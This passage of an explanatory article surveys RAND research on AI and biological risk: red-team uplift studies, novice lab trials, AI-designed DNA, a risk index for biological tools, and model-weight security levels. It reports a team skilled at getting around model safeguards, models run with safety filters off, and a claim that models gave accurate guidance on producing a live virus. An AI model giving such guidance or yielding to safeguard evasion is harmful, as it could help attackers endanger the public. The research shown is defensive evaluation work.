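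RAND spread this work over several units, and some of its best-known research on AI and biology came from outside the Meselson Center.

### The red-team study

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested whether large language models helped attackers plan better than the internet alone did. Large language models are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in words or code. The test was a red-team study, in which experts play the attacker to find out what an attacker could do. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published a preliminary report in October 2023 and the results in January 2024.

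Mouton and colleagues asked twelve teams of three researchers to each write a plan for a biological attack. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could spend up to 80 hours. Each plan had to fit one of four invented scenarios, whose attackers included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model, each a different one. Mouton and colleagues assigned the teams at random and did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023.

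Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), with four judging the biology and four the operation. Mouton and colleagues combined the two average scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 and 3 gets 3, although both have an ordinary average of 3. The geometric mean suits the problem because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails.

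| Team's access | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and model A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with a language model did slightly worse. The p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this big about 64 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when that figure is below 5 percent. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

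With so few teams, the study could detect only differences of about one point or more, which is a lot when the typical plan scores 3.5. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need a sample ten times larger to detect a difference of 0.22. Model A also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. The result therefore partly reflects the companies' safeguards and is weaker evidence about what a model without them could do. The study also tested only planning, not laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

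Three extra teams showed how much a team's members affected its score. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models got the lowest and third-lowest of all 15 scores. A team skilled at getting around models' safeguards got the highest, 5.24, but mostly by reading academic papers carefully. Its score was probably too high, because the experts did not discuss its plan at their final meeting, where discussion lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

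A RAND catalog record credits the study to GER's Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, but the study's acknowledgments place that program in the National Security Research Division. There, Mouton and colleagues thank the program's leaders for overseeing quality assurance and Jeff Alstott, the director of TASP, for overseeing the portfolio that included the study. They do not mention the Meselson Center. The study is therefore better attributed to TASP. They also thank Matheny for stressing the importance of research on AI and biological risks, so some of the interest came from the top of RAND.

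### Do attackers need hands-on skill?

An attacker with a good plan still has to do the laboratory work. Many safety assessments assume that this work takes "tacit knowledge", skill that people pick up through practice and can't easily put into words. The assumption is reassuring because a language model can't pass on such skill.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that it is wrong. McKelvey had also contributed to the Meselson Center's biodefense report. Their paper first appeared in June 2025, before the merger, and RAND published the final version that December. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, presents the paper as CAST's work.

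Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb for an attack in 2011. He had no scientific training and relied heavily on information from the internet. Written instructions were not enough. He also had to choose between methods and fix unexpected problems, which he managed without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complicated than the laboratory work needed for animal viruses. They argue that what people call tacit knowledge is a collection of smaller abilities, many of which a language model can describe in words.

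Brent and McKelvey then talked with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus, and that models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. They also criticized standard tests for overlooking the help AI gives to people who already have some skill.

The bomb-maker's case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult techniques alone. But it is a single success, in chemistry, and it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The conversations show that the models could describe the work, but not that a beginner could follow the description.

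Peppin, Reuel and colleagues raised a similar objection in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), six months before Brent and McKelvey's paper appeared. They reviewed the published research and pointed out that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release the biological agent. They knew of no experiment that had tested whether information from a language model helps with these later steps. They also cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials.

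Peppin and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time posed no immediate risk. But the experiments they reviewed were few and small, so their review supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody had demonstrated such a risk. They themselves criticized one study of students for having no comparison group that used only the internet, and RAND's study for having no group that used only a language model. Several of them also worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models.

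The best test of the dispute so far is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that modeled making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models with their safety filters switched off.

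Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with language models got further in the intermediate steps, and a later analysis estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

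The trial is evidence against Brent and McKelvey's claim about AI, since it used newer models than they did and still found at most a modest benefit. It is more favorable to their claim about tacit knowledge. Five beginners completed the core work without AI or instruction in the techniques, so previous training was not essential, but they had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find.

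### Laboratories without hands

A beginner's lack of skill matters less if the laboratory work is automated. In a July 2026 interview with RAND, Nevo said that AI models could now use cloud laboratories, automated facilities that customers operate remotely, to design and make "potentially concerning products" with no human involved. He added that RAND's evaluations showed models getting closer to making pathogens on their own.

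Published experiments support part of this. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can use software and work through a series of steps. The agents beat the median human expert on all three practical biology tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot. In three trials, a robot ran a model's code and assembled DNA correctly.

For *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), Kyle Brady and colleagues at CAST tested a similar step from computer to laboratory by asking eight models to design DNA that a machine could make. Older models repeatedly made a small mistake that would have ruined the result, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it. The researchers built one harmless design by an older model, and it worked after minor changes to the model's laboratory instructions.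 Several models refused every request involving a dangerous virus, but the researchers warned against relying on these refusals because they had not seriously tried to get around them.

But people still took part in that experiment. Other accounts from the same summer are also more cautious than Nevo's. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed DNA, describes the links between AI design software and automated laboratories as typically mock or dry runs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treated agents that coordinate a whole biological workflow as a near-future development.

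Nevo gave no details of the experiments behind his statement, so his claim is hard to compare with the published work. RAND may have seen more than it has published, which would fit its caution about information hazards. If he is right, trials with beginners will become a poor measure of the danger, and the cloud laboratories' checks on customers and orders will matter more.

### Rating the biological tools

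Like language models, AI-enabled biological tools could help an attacker. These tools are software built for biological work, such as predicting or designing proteins. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, developed the Global Risk Index to work out which of them need attention first. RAND included the index in the newsletter that announced the merger, but the Meselson Center did not publish the index.

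*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) identifies 1,131 tools from 76 countries in eight categories, including protein engineering and vaccine design. It rates 57 of them, chosen to represent the most advanced capabilities, on how much their capabilities could contribute to misuse and on their maturity and availability. It then combines the two ratings into a composite score for each tool.

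RAND reported that the index rated 13 tools "red", meaning they are a high priority for safeguards, and 15 "amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60 percent of the red tools were open source, so anyone could download copies that could not later be recalled.

The researchers had chosen the most advanced tools, so although almost a quarter of the 57 were rated red, this doesn't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. A red rating is a reason to test a tool and isn't itself based on such a test. Zakaria recommended urgent red-teaming of the priority tools. Peppin and colleagues had doubted that such software was much of a threat, since even AlphaFold, a program for predicting protein structures, often did worse than laboratory measurements when researchers used its predictions in drug design.

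Using these tools normally takes expertise, which a language model might supply. At CAST, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven AI agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* Many of the agents scored around 80 percent when asked which tool performed a certain function, but all did worse when the question was part of a realistic biological project. The agents could also operate two tools, though most made mistakes on some attempts, often in handling data. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help. An attacker with no expertise would therefore get some help from an agent but might not notice its mistakes.

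Without updates, the index would soon go out of date. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a continuously updated version that RAND is now building. Software will search for new tools and screen them before experts review the important ones. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments.

### Making the tests cheaper

Testing language models is slow and expensive if experts have to read every answer. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the grading. They asked 11 models how to perform common laboratory techniques and had an automated grader score the answers against a list of criteria. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest.

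In early checks, the grader did about as well as human experts. Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. CAST used automated grading again for its 2026 study of biological tools, this time with a jury of several AI models.

Cheap grading does not help much if the questions have become too easy. In April 2026 the research organization SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which beat every human expert on fixed-answer tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such tests are no longer of much use for assessing a model. The recent improvement was mostly on the hardest tasks, which researchers also consider the most relevant to real danger.

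### Keeping models from thieves

The Meselson Center's connection to AI security is clearest in the work of its director, Nevo. RAND lists *Securing AI Model Weights* and a playbook on the same subject, both from 2024, among Nevo's publications. A single theft of a model's weights may give someone else a model that a company spent a fortune to train.

The 2024 report sets out five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger kind of attacker:

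1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal groups and disloyal employees
4. routine operations by leading state hackers
5. the most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them

The levels give companies and governments a common way to discuss how much security a model needs. A company whose model could do little harm might settle for the second level. If a later model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the company would have to ask whether a criminal group or a foreign government might want the model, and strengthen its defenses accordingly.

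RAND doesn't name the AI companies that use Nevo's standard, but Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels in its safety framework to describe the protection its models should have. The top level is hard to reach. Nevo told RAND that a leading state can spend billions of dollars and combine hacking with physical break-ins and insiders. RAND's recommendations for secure data centers are meant to counter even attacks of this kind.

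Protecting weights doesn't help with models that companies give away. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the three models that Brent and McKelvey tested, was already free to download. Testing for dangerous abilities in such models needs to happen before release.

### Canary and the work at CAST

Canary, a joint project of RAND and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tries to do this. According to RAND's *Canary*, RAND contributes its experience in policy research, and METR contributes its expertise in testing how AI behaves when it acts on its own. The main funder is the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program housed at the conference organization TED. Matheny called Canary the first project to apply RAND's approach to advanced AI systems still in development.

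The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) lists three dangers to test for: cyberattacks, biological attacks and AI acting autonomously. The goal is that by 2027 any new AI system will be able to undergo rigorous safety tests before release. Meeting this goal would not stop a company from skipping the tests or releasing its system whatever the result.

Nevo said the project had helped show industry and governments how to evaluate open-source models. It had also found that testing models as agents can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. This is plausible, since answering a question about a laboratory robot is different from writing code that makes one work.

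CAST has also moved from measuring the danger to looking for remedies. In January 2026, it and Helena, a partner organization, brought 22 experts, including AI researchers and biotechnology leaders, to Washington for a workshop on reducing AIxBio risks. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) describes the workshop. TASP had worked on similar questions before the merger. With RAND's Frontiers of Technology Hub, it prepared *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a report on another workshop. Participants in that workshop recommended agreeing in advance on measurable warning signs and on what to do if an AI system shows them.

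In August 2026 RAND published nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), they include restricting access to risky biological tools and data and making it harder to get the materials for a weapon. Restrictions like these could slow medical research, which uses the same tools and data. RAND also counted public health preparedness as deterrence, presumably because an attacker has less to gain from an outbreak that the target can contain.
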